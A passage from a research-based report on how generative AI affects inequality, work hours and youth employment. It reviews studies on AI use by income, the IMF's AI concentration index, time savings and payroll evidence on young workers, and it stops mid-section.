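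When more people can do expert work, pay for it can also fall. London cab drivers spent years memorizing the city's streets, and then navigation apps let anyone find the way. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of job postings in 39 countries that is consistent with this pattern. It found that after ChatGPT's launch, wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks rather than the expert ones.

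### Bailey's two futures

Autor wrote in early 2024, when AI mostly advised people who then did the work. Since then, companies have built *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Who Benefits From AI?*, Bailey (2026) asks who will command these agents and describes two possible futures.

In one scenario, a small elite of people and firms command large numbers of AI agents while everyone else competes against them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has predicted that its 75,000 employees could eventually work alongside 7.5 million agents, or 100 each. Bailey worries that managing agents takes clear writing, delegation and quality control, skills already more common among people with more education and income. So far, AI use also rises with income.

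Bailey describes a possible future in which AI agents serve as a team of experts for people who could never afford one. Someone with a business idea but no capital could have agents do her accounting, marketing and programming. He sees early signs of this in a jump in AI-related business formation in 2023 and in low-wage Claude users who report taking on tasks once out of their reach. He thinks whether this happens depends on choices about training, the redesign of work and help for beginners.

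Both futures could also happen at once. A new founder might use ten agents to run a business she could never have run alone, and still lose her customers to a firm with ten thousand agents. As agents improve, managing them may take less skill, which would remove one advantage of educated users, but people with more money could still rent more agents or better ones.

### Leveling within jobs and gaps between them

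The main objection to the leveling argument comes from Sam Manning of GovAI, a research center on AI governance. Manning points out in *AI's impact on income inequality in the US* (2024) that the experiments compare people who do the same job. AI can narrow the gaps within every occupation and still widen the gaps between occupations.

AI could narrow pay gaps within workplaces while widening the gap between occupations. Suppose pay follows productivity, and a call center pays its weakest agent $30,000 and its best $40,000, while a law firm pays its weakest lawyer $100,000 and its best $200,000. AI then raises the weakest agent's pay by 10% and leaves the best agent's unchanged, but raises the weakest lawyer's pay by 30% and the best lawyer's by 10%. The midpoint of the agents' pay rises from $35,000 to $36,500, and the midpoint of the lawyers' pay rises from $150,000 to $175,000. Measured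 by these midpoints, the lawyers go from earning about 4.3 times as much as the agents to about 4.8 times as much.

Manning thinks something like this is likely in the near term, because AI helps most with work done at a computer. His research with colleagues found that AI's potential to speed up work was highest in occupations paying around $90,000 a year and stayed high above that. But this measures exposure to AI, which might replace those workers instead of helping them. Pay could then become more equal because well-paid people lose. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) finds that firms have an especially strong incentive to automate high-wage tasks, since these offer the largest savings. Automating them would narrow some wage gaps without making anyone at the bottom better off, and the savings could go to shareholders.

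The experiments also studied people who already had the jobs, so they can't measure whether a firm will hire the next novice. Manning expects customer service to shift from answering questions to supervising AI and handling the few cases it can't resolve. Firms would then need fewer people, and would probably not choose novices to supervise the AI. He cites Klarna, a Swedish payments company that laid off 700 employees and reported about a year later that its AI was doing the work of 700 agents. The payroll evidence on young workers is consistent with his concern but doesn't prove it.

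Leveling could increase or reduce the hiring of novices. If a novice with AI performs like a veteran, a firm might hire more novices because they cost less. But if the assistant produces good work almost regardless of the person's effort, as Cruces and colleagues found on their task, the firm may have less reason to hire a novice at all. Knowing how to use AI does seem to help applicants compete for a job, though it doesn't create more openings. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience compared invented CVs, and mentioning AI skills raised the chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points.

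### Whether falling prices answer the objection

One reply to Manning is that living standards depend on prices as well as pay. *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that when automation eliminates jobs it also lowers prices, which leaves people with more money to spend and creates jobs elsewhere. Weavers waited a long time for those other jobs, but buyers can benefit sooner. A tenant who gets free help with an eviction notice benefits whether or not AI makes pay in legal work more unequal. Manning's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that AI will make incomes more equal than against Murinko's claim that it gives people access to help.

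That access depends on AI being cheap. Arora notes that mobile data in India was once prohibitively expensive and is now among the cheapest in the world, and that Chinese companies offer AI models at a fraction of the cost of American ones. Many of these models are open, so anyone can download and adapt them. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, agrees that cheaper and open models lower the barriers for new firms, though these firms still depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

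According to Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI to fill the global health care gap* (2026), an AI system that looks for malaria in microscope images cost about $180,000 to train and run in 2022. By late 2025, each additional test in a large program cost less than $0.30, which is low enough to matter to a poor clinic. In many places, that is less than the cost of the usual rapid test once transport and refrigeration are included. The two figures do not show how fast the price fell, because the first covers training and running the system and the second covers only one more test.

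Even cheap AI tools are not affordable everywhere. Kujenga Amani's *Research-Based Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by an African scholar of agribusiness and peacebuilding, warns that some African institutions still can't pay for advanced tools, and that AI could therefore widen gaps in knowledge. Barr raises the possibility that workers with the most advanced and expensive models will outcompete those with basic ones. If so, a poor user could fall further behind even if her AI improves every year. But price doesn't explain why the struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs did worse, since the researchers had provided the assistant.

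Lower AI prices also give employers more reason to cut jobs. In the invented firm with 100 clerks, the AI tool cost $100,000 a year, and cutting ten posts brought the owners $400,000. If the tool's price fell to $10,000, a small charity might afford it, but the owners' gain from cutting the ten posts would rise to $490,000.

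## Who uses AI at work and who keeps the time it saves

A cheap AI tool saves workers time only if they have a use for it in their job and their employer allows it. In the United States, both are much more likely for well-paid workers. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked employed Americans whether they had used AI in their job during the past year. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026) reports that 15.9% of those earning under $50,000 had, compared with 66.3% of those earning over $200,000. Among college graduates, 58.7% had used it, compared with 22.9% of workers without a degree.

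### Who uses AI

Estimates of overall use depend on the question asked. The New York survey found that 39% of workers had used AI in the past year. In a summer 2026 survey of 20,275 workers, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% used it for work at least once a month. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, based on a March 2026 survey, found that 55% had ever used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks.

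People with more education used AI more in all three surveys. In the Census survey, 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. Among people who had used AI at work, 30% of men had done so every day of the previous week, compared with 17% of women.

Workers don't always have a choice about using AI. In the New York survey, 37% said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11% said their employer prohibited them. Only 15.9% had an employer that offered training, though 38% thought training was important. Workers without a degree were willing to give up a larger share of their pay for training than graduates were, but they were less likely to have an employer that offered it.

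Exposure scores are only a rough guide to who uses AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers up to ten important tasks from their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used AI for. About 87% of computer and information research scientists used AI at work, as did 80% of chief executives, 14% of janitors and 8% of receptionists. Exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score.

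Medical secretaries are an exception to the predictions. Exposure suggested that 61% of them would use AI, but Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a plain-language account of the same research, puts the actual figure at 16.8%. Bick and colleagues explain such gaps with a model in which a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain outweighs the drawbacks, including the effort of learning to use it and any rules about confidential records. An exposure score estimates only the gain. Jobs with more AI use than predicted tended to give people a lot of freedom over how they work, which gives some support to the idea that AI's benefits come more easily to people who already have autonomy.

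AI use also varies widely among people who do nearly the same work. In about 40% of occupations, between a fifth and a half of workers use AI, and no task has a usage rate above 70%. People who use it for one task tend to start using it for others, so a worker whose employer bans it may also miss the chance to learn.

### How much time it saves, and for whom

The growth in time saved seems to come mainly from more people using AI for more of their work. According to The FRED Blog, the share of American workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of work hours in which they used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, while the share of hours saved grew more slowly, to 2.2%. Each hour of use therefore saved about 23 minutes at the start and 21 minutes at the end, which is surprising because the tools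 improved greatly over that period. New users may still have been learning, or people may have moved on to tasks where AI helps less.

Time savings vary widely around the average of 53 minutes a week for all workers. Among people in the Census survey who had used AI at work in the last week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours, and 15% more than four hours. One in ten said it saved no time, and 3% said it made their work take longer.

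Lazer and colleagues found an even more unequal split. A third of all workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, but the 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of the time saved. When they valued each hour according to household income, the top 10% of workers had 68% of the total value.

In the same survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree and 20% of high school graduates said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Most of that gap exists because fewer high school graduates use AI. About 74% of workers with a graduate degree used it monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Among these users, roughly four in five of those with a graduate degree and two thirds of the high school graduates saved an hour or more. If high school graduates were as likely to use AI as people with graduate degrees, and two thirds of the users still saved an hour,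 about 49% of all high school graduates would save that much, which would close roughly three quarters of the gap. This estimate is too high, because many of the non-users drive, cook or care for patients, and a chatbot can do little of that work. Only 20% of workers in hospitality and service jobs saved an hour or more, compared with 74% in information and technology.

These figures, too, are workers' own estimates. Lazer and colleagues also recruited their sample online without random selection, though they weighted it to match the population. The income gradient is more reliable than the exact number of hours, because it appears in surveys with different methods and questions.

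### The AI concentration index

To compare countries, Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used records of Claude conversations from more than 100 countries. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to an occupational task and estimates how long the task would take with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen then calculate how far the time savings in each country tilt toward its higher-paid occupations. Their *AI concentration index*, or ACI, is

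ACI = (2 ÷ μ) × Σ [g × (R − ½) × e]

For each group of occupations, g is its share of all the hours AI saves in the country and e is its share of employment. R is its position on the country's wage ladder, which runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Each group is placed at the midpoint of the stretch its workers occupy. Σ means adding up the results for all groups, and μ is the sum of g × e, which puts the result on a standard scale. Groups in the lower half of the ladder have a negative R − ½ and pull the index down, while groups in the upper half push it up. The index can range from −1 to +1.

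Fan and Nguyen illustrate the formula with a country that has three occupations of equal size:

| Occupation, from lowest to highest paid | Share of jobs (e) | Share of hours saved (g) | Wage position (R) | g × (R − ½) × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food service | 1/3 | 0.10 | 1/6 | −0.011 |
| Administration | 1/3 | 0.20 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Software | 1/3 | 0.70 | 5/6 | +0.078 |

The last column adds up to about 0.067. Since μ is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.70) ÷ 3, or 1/3, the formula multiplies this sum by 6, which gives an index of 0.4. If AI spread until food service had 20% of the savings, administration 30% and software 50%, the index would fall to 0.2, and with equal shares it would be zero.

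In February 2026 the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the gains are spread fairly widely in the United States and go almost entirely to the top in Tanzania. But in their American figures, professionals account for 84% of the hours saved while holding 23% of jobs.

The index depends partly on how many well-paid jobs a country has. If American professionals received every hour that AI saved, the index would still be only about 0.53, because they make up so much of the workforce and managers rank above them. In Tanzania, professionals are fewer than 5% of workers, so the same pattern of use produces an index close to 1. Much of the difference between the two countries therefore comes from how rare professional jobs are in Tanzania, and much less from how broadly Americans share the gains.

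A smaller problem is that the formula counts each group's size twice, because it multiplies e by g, which is already a total for the whole group. This makes no difference when all groups are the same size, as in the example. For the United States, the standard concentration index from health economics, which counts size once, would be about 0.44, still a clear tilt toward higher-paid work.

The tilt is shrinking in a growing number of countries. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. People were using Claude more for education, sales and office work, and programming's share of conversations was falling. The decline was slightly faster where English is an official language, possibly because AI models have learned more about those countries' laws, schools and business practices. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that some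 of the decline may only reflect a change in who uses Claude, which was especially popular with programmers at first.

### What the $2.7 trillion estimate leaves out

Fan and Nguyen also estimate what this saved time is worth. They multiply the number of AI conversations about each task by the hours saved per conversation and by the hourly wage in that occupation. For modifying existing software, they assume 34.2 million conversations a week, each saving 3.24 hours. At an American programmer's wage of about $51 an hour, the time saved on this task alone would be worth $5.6 billion a week.

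Fan and Nguyen use each country's wages to arrive at a total of $2.7 trillion a year for 86 countries, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. High-income countries account for 96% of it. The total depends heavily on a guess about how much people use AI. They assume 200 million Claude conversations a week and a quarter of the market for professional use for Claude, which implies 800 million conversations a week on all platforms. Other plausible assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

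Several other weaknesses affect the total, the index or both. The conversations come from one company's chat service and cover a single week in each round of data. They leave out China and most use of AI inside companies' own software. Claude itself estimated how long the tasks take. The total also leaves out what AI costs to run and what workers lose if it displaces them.

Bick and colleagues raise a further doubt about chat records, which usually don't include the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers have occupations that list this task. Most people who edit are probably lawyers, managers or researchers working on their own reports. Fan and Nguyen also use tasks to match Claude conversations to occupations, so they may credit some of the savings to the wrong occupation.

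Even a perfect version of the index would measure only in which jobs workers save time, not whether a programmer who saves three hours goes home early or gets another assignment. Fan and Nguyen do not answer that question.

### Where the saved time goes

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a 200-person American technology company whose employees had broad access to AI. Ye regularly watched people work, sat in on meetings and did more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts of the university's business school that they had not set out to test whether AI reduces work. They found that employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

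Ye describes three ways this happened. People took on work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, during what used to be breaks. They also worked on several things at once, sometimes running AI agents in the background while they reviewed code or attended a meeting.

Many enjoyed this at the time and described a sense of momentum and new abilities. Looking at their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye thinks the extra effort can become the new standard, so people push themselves further. She recommends deliberate pauses, protected time to concentrate and handling non-urgent AI output in batches. The study shows in detail how work can expand, but it covers one technology company and has no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how common the pattern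 is.

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, looked for longer hours in a much larger sample, using the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spent the previous day. They left out the technology industry and compared occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI with those at the 25th. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release, weekly work time rose by 3.75 hours more in the highly exposed occupations, and leisure fell by about as much. In their longer study, covering 2004 to 2023, the lost leisure was mostly time spent relaxing, socializing or traveling, while screen time hardly changed.

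An effect of 3.75 hours seems too large for ChatGPT alone. Even in late 2024, American workers used generative AI for only 4.1% of their work hours, or about an hour and 40 minutes of a 40-hour week. People in exposed occupations used it more than average, but exposure is a poor measure of use. Something else, such as the continuing adjustment after the pandemic, may have lengthened the working week in office jobs in 2023. Over the longer period the difference was 2.25 hours, and it was about half that when Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time.

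Their evidence on monitoring is more persuasive. After the pandemic began in 2020, employees who could work from home worked about 2.2 more hours a week if their occupation was highly exposed to AI surveillance than if it was not. Self-employed people in similar occupations showed no such increase. This fits the explanation that employees worked longer because their employers could watch them.

### Who captures the surplus

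Workers who keep most of the gain when AI makes them more productive can take some of it as free time. Workers who don't keep it have less reason to cut their hours, and their employers may ask for more hours because each one is worth more. Bargaining power should therefore affect hours, and Jiang and colleagues found that it did. Where firms were struggling to attract and keep skilled staff, the increase in hours associated with AI was about 2.9 hours a week smaller than elsewhere.

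Hours tended to rise more in industries where firms competed harder for customers. This competition forces firms to pass savings on through lower prices or better service, which leaves less to share with their staff. Jiang and colleagues conclude that much of the surplus went to firms and consumers, although pay also rose in occupations that AI complemented. Workers rated their jobs lower on Glassdoor, an employer review site, where exposure to AI was higher, but by less than 1% of the average rating. This suggests that people did not become happier at work, and is only weak evidence that they became unhappier.

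In the invented firm with 100 clerks, a clerk who saved four hours a week could go home early only if the owners agreed. The research suggests that owners are more likely to agree when they would have trouble replacing the worker. That tends to favor people with rare skills, who are often already well paid, though seniority and a high salary don't guarantee free time. A lawyer whose clients expect faster answers may spend the hour she saves on their work.

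### What monitoring software records

ActivTrak (2026), which sells software for tracking employees' computer activity, has published records that seem to show AI adding to work. The records cover 163,638 employees at 1,111 organizations from 2023 to 2025. The company stands to profit if managers believe they need to measure AI's effects, and its customers are all employers that already monitor their staff.

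ActivTrak compared how 10,584 users at 376 companies worked in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. IT Brief New Zealand reports that time spent in every category of work software rose, by between 27% and 346%. Time on email rose by 104%, and on chat and messaging by 145%. AI users also had 23 fewer minutes of uninterrupted concentration a day.

These increases are hard to reconcile with the company's figures for its whole sample. TechIntelPro's *ActivTrak 2026 Report* (2026) gives the average workday as 8 hours 44 minutes, nine minutes shorter than before. If everyone had spent at least 27% more time on every kind of work software, the day should have become much longer, unless they had previously done a lot of work away from these programs. The people in the before-and-after comparison may be unusual, or may have started using AI because they had taken on a demanding project.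 The share of employees whom ActivTrak considers at risk of burnout also fell to 5%. The records are useful evidence that computer work has become more fragmented, but they don't establish that AI made it heavier.

### Whether AI lightens the workload

The strongest evidence that AI can save workers time comes from a randomized experiment. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month experiment, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. Because chance determined who received the tool, differences in people's projects or personalities are unlikely to explain the result.

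Workers in South Korea also seem to have kept some of the time AI saved them. Suh and Oh, economists at the country's central bank, surveyed 5,512 workers in mid-2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). AI reduced the working time of those who had used it in the past week by 3.8% on average, although about half saw almost no change. Across all workers, including non-users, the average reduction was 1.4%.

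Suh and Oh asked separately how much each person produced, and found almost no connection between saving time and producing more. They think workers took much of the saved time as *on-the-job leisure*, doing the same work with less effort and more slack in the day. People who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs. Less experienced workers saved more time than experienced ones, though college graduates were more likely to use AI.

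This kind of leisure may not last. Workers can keep slack in their day only while their employers don't notice it or don't mind. Tracking software makes it easier to notice, and managers who use AI themselves know better how long a task should now take. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of people in workplaces where almost everyone used AI said their employer had come to expect more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few colleagues used it. This difference is consistent with early users keeping their saved time until everyone else catches up, though some of it could be due to demanding employers pushing their staff to adopt AI.

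AI makes many tasks lighter and has freed an hour or two a week for many users, but it does not reliably reduce their workload. The experiment and the Korean survey are better evidence that AI relieves workers than ActivTrak's records are that it adds to their work, though the experiment and the survey date from 2025 or earlier, when fewer people used AI and many employers had not yet adjusted their targets. Workers are most likely to keep the time they save if their targets stay the same or if they can bargain over them. Many low-paid workers have no saved time to bargain over because they don't use AI.

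## Which workers have lost jobs, openings or pay

In the United States, most of the evidence that AI leaves people without work concerns those who can't find a job in the first place, mainly people in their early twenties trying to start office careers. Older workers in the same occupations have mostly kept their jobs, though their pay may have grown a little more slowly. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

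### The gap among young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a company that handles payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using the AI model GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks. They compared workers of the same age in the two most exposed fifths with those in the three least exposed.

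They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment at these firms rose about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and it rose about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

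The 19% is the gap in young people's employment between exposed occupations and the others, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Their employment fell about 11% in exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. If each group had started with 1,000 people, the exposed group would now have 890 and the other group 1,100. The difference is 210 people, or 19% of 1,100.

About half of the gap is therefore growth in other jobs, and the figure is right only if exposed jobs would have grown just as fast without AI. If they would have stayed level, the shortfall is 11%. The comparison can also count the same person twice. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a physical therapy aide is missing from one group and added to the other.

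Of every 100 young workers at these firms in November 2022, about 57 were in exposed occupations. By June 2026 that number had fallen to about 51, while the number in other occupations had risen from 43 to about 47. Total employment of young workers therefore fell by only about 2%, but employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

The gap is still widening. It was 15% by the same measure in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study highlighted other figures, such as 13%, but those were calculated differently and can't show the trend.

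### Fewer hires rather than more departures

A firm's young workforce can shrink because more people leave or because the firm hires fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that departures among young workers fell after 2022, at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as elsewhere. Hiring also fell, and it fell more in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones. A firm that waited for ten clerks to retire and did not replace them would produce this pattern.

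These figures could still mask a rise in layoffs, because departures include people who quit, and people quit less when other jobs are hard to find. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. The first layoffs that can be linked to AI are mainly in finance and information technology, according to DG Trésor, the French Treasury. It adds that some employers blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons, so their announcements are a poor guide to which layoffs AI has caused.

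### Where the declines are

The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where AI use is mostly automating. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use. The difference was under 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Using AI to complement workers had no clear connection with young people's employment, but was associated with about 2 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

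Age may matter because AI is good at what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. An experienced accountant also knows things that nobody has written down, such as which clients tend to leave things out. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal, written knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on knowledge gained through practice. But only the pattern for experienced workers remains after accounting for how many graduates work in each occupation.

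Women do more work exposed to AI than men at every age, and employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men. Experience may also protect workers without a degree less than it protects graduates. In occupations with few graduates, a gap between more and less exposed jobs appears up to age 30.

These results support part of Collinsworth's distribution claim, since seniority does seem to shelter people. The part about low income has less support. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Morgan Stanley figures showing median pay of $97,000 in highly exposed occupations and $46,000 in those with low exposure. Many of the young people who can't get into the exposed occupations are missing out on fairly good careers, and some come from comfortable families.

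### Reasons for doubt

Among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons not to attribute the whole gap to AI, the biggest of which is education. When they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks to about 9 points. In a second sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

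Which figure is better depends on why graduates are having trouble. If employers want fewer of them because AI can do what colleges teach, then adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is closer to the truth. If the pandemic disrupted their education and left them less prepared, the adjustment is right. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed jobs, which suggests that something besides AI is affecting graduates. But education can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between more and less exposed jobs does appear in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

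A second doubt is whether the decline after ChatGPT was only a correction after the pandemic boom. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, when office workers could work from home, and then lost ground. By November 2022, young workers in those occupations were back to about where they had been in 2018 and 2019, relative to others. A correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years and took them about 17 points lower.

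The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem, because it over-represents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll records. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in both. Their results differ most for education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the discrepancy. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at small or new firms that the payroll sample misses.

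Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap after accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening after rates had come down. Leaving out technology companies also made little difference. Remote work is harder to rule out. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much of the apparent connection between AI exposure and junior hiring, whereas the payroll data show a smaller role for it. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can do. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) describes the same overlap in France.

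### Apollo's case that AI slows pay

Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, argue instead in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that AI has so far held down pay without reducing employment. They combined government figures on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 with Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. They compared how pay changed after the start of 2023 in occupations with more and less AI use. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a recession.

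Edlich and Slok count an occupation as highly exposed if people use Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 occupations qualify, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry workers, and together they employ 5.8 million people. Edlich and Slok report that wages adjusted for inflation grew 6.7 percentage points less in these occupations. This is the total difference between the period before 2023 and the period since, not a yearly one. They put the loss at 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and found no significant loss in the highest-paid quarter.

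The 6.7-point loss depends heavily on the cutoff for high exposure, which makes it less reliable. When Edlich and Slok lowered the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss shrank to 1.9 points. When they raised it to 0.6, the loss was 1.7 points and no longer statistically significant. If AI use were holding pay down, the stricter cutoff should have produced a larger loss than the looser one.

The 6.7 points are probably the predicted difference between an occupation where people use AI for nothing (an exposure score of 0) and one where they use it for everything (a score of 1), rather than the difference between the 11 occupations and the rest. Edlich and Slok also give an estimate for blue-collar work, which they could calculate only by using each occupation's exposure score, because none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar. The 11 occupations have an average score of about 0.63 and the others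 about 0.16. If so, the predicted difference between the two groups is 0.47 × 6.7, or about 3 points.

The same correction would shrink the study's most alarming number, a 24.3% loss for service workers. Concierges have a score of 0.19, so their predicted loss would be about 5%. Edlich and Slok advise caution about the service figure because it is based on few occupations.

Their list of individual occupations also suggests a small effect. Between 2022 and 2024, average real pay fell about 0.9% across the 11 highly exposed occupations and rose about 0.4% across all 321. Programmers' pay fell 6.1%, but pay rose 2.6% for customer service representatives and 3.2% for data entry workers, who are among the lower-paid workers in the group.

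The finding on employment is weaker still. Edlich and Slok estimate that employment fell by 6.4% in exposed occupations, but the true change could be anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. They also found statistically significant employment declines in service occupations and in the second-lowest-paid quarter of occupations. The overall estimate is too uncertain to rule out substantial job losses, although Lichtenberg concluded from the study that workers are losing raises rather than jobs.

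### How the two studies fit together

The studies seem to disagree about whether jobs or pay are adjusting, but they measure different things.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Edlich and Slok |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Monthly payrolls of individual workers | Yearly averages for whole occupations |
| Period | 2021 to mid-2026, with some comparisons from 2018 | 2015 to 2025 |
| Main measure of exposure | Tasks that AI could speed up | Tasks that people use Claude for |
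| Most exposed group | Two fifths of occupations | 11 of 321 occupations |
| Age | Separate results for each age group | All ages together |

Age probably matters most. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so if their employment in an occupation falls by 11% and nobody else's changes, total employment in that occupation falls by about 1%. Edlich and Slok could not have detected a change that small. Their result would be expected even if the payroll study is right about young workers.

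The measures of exposure also put some large occupations in different groups. Software developers are among the most exposed workers in GPT-4's ratings, but their score in the Claude data is only 0.29, so Edlich and Slok do not count them as highly exposed.

The studies' findings on pay are closer to each other than their headlines suggest. Average pay in an occupation can rise without anyone getting a raise if firms stop hiring beginners, who earn less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at people who stayed with the same firm. These workers' base pay grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, but the difference was small and not specific to young workers.

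Part of Apollo's result may also have causes other than AI. After the pandemic, restaurants and other employers that needed people on site had trouble finding staff, and many raised pay. Low-paid office workers, whose jobs are more exposed to AI, could have fallen behind for that reason alone. Edlich and Slok accept that the pandemic's aftermath may have affected their estimates. Wage growth has also been slow in general. Lichtenberg cites David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who thinks low hiring makes it unusually hard for workers to move to a better-paid job, and notes that fewer than 7% of private-sector workers belong to a union.

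An IESE Business School study used data on 138 million workers to compare firms instead of occupations. According to Lichtenberg, starting pay at firms more exposed to AI fell most for junior jobs, fell less for mid-level ones, and stayed level or rose for senior ones. These firms also hired fewer juniors relative to mid-level staff. This fits the idea that employers need beginners less. But the pay finding conflicts with the payroll records, in which young recruits' starting pay had no obvious relationship to AI exposure.

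The shortage of openings for young workers is better established than the loss of pay. AI may have slowed raises in some exposed occupations by two or three percent in total, but this evidence can't support a much larger figure, and the true effect may be close to zero.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Young workers in France show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, as in the United States. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

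Permanent contracts matter in France because landlords and banks often ask for one. A young person on a string of temporary contracts has little security but would be counted as employed, just like someone with a permanent contract.

In a survey of euro area firms that the Banque de France (2026) analyzed, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. There was no clear pattern in construction and trade. The survey measured expected rather than actual employment growth, and firms that are already growing may have more money to spend on AI.

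Youth hiring has fallen in Canada too, but Statistics Canada doubts that AI is responsible, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

Denmark provides some of the best evidence that AI's early effects on existing workers were small. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average changes of more than about 2%. The study's main advantage is that they asked workers about AI use instead of inferring it from job titles. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

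None of the studies found a large fall in total employment, even though these countries have different labor laws and economic growth rates. The studies do not show whether the fall in youth hiring has one cause or several.

### Writers and illustrators

Collinsworth was especially worried about artists and writers, many of whom work for themselves. The payroll study covers employees, and so do the government figures that Edlich and Slok used. Those figures do show large changes in some creative occupations between 2022 and 2024:

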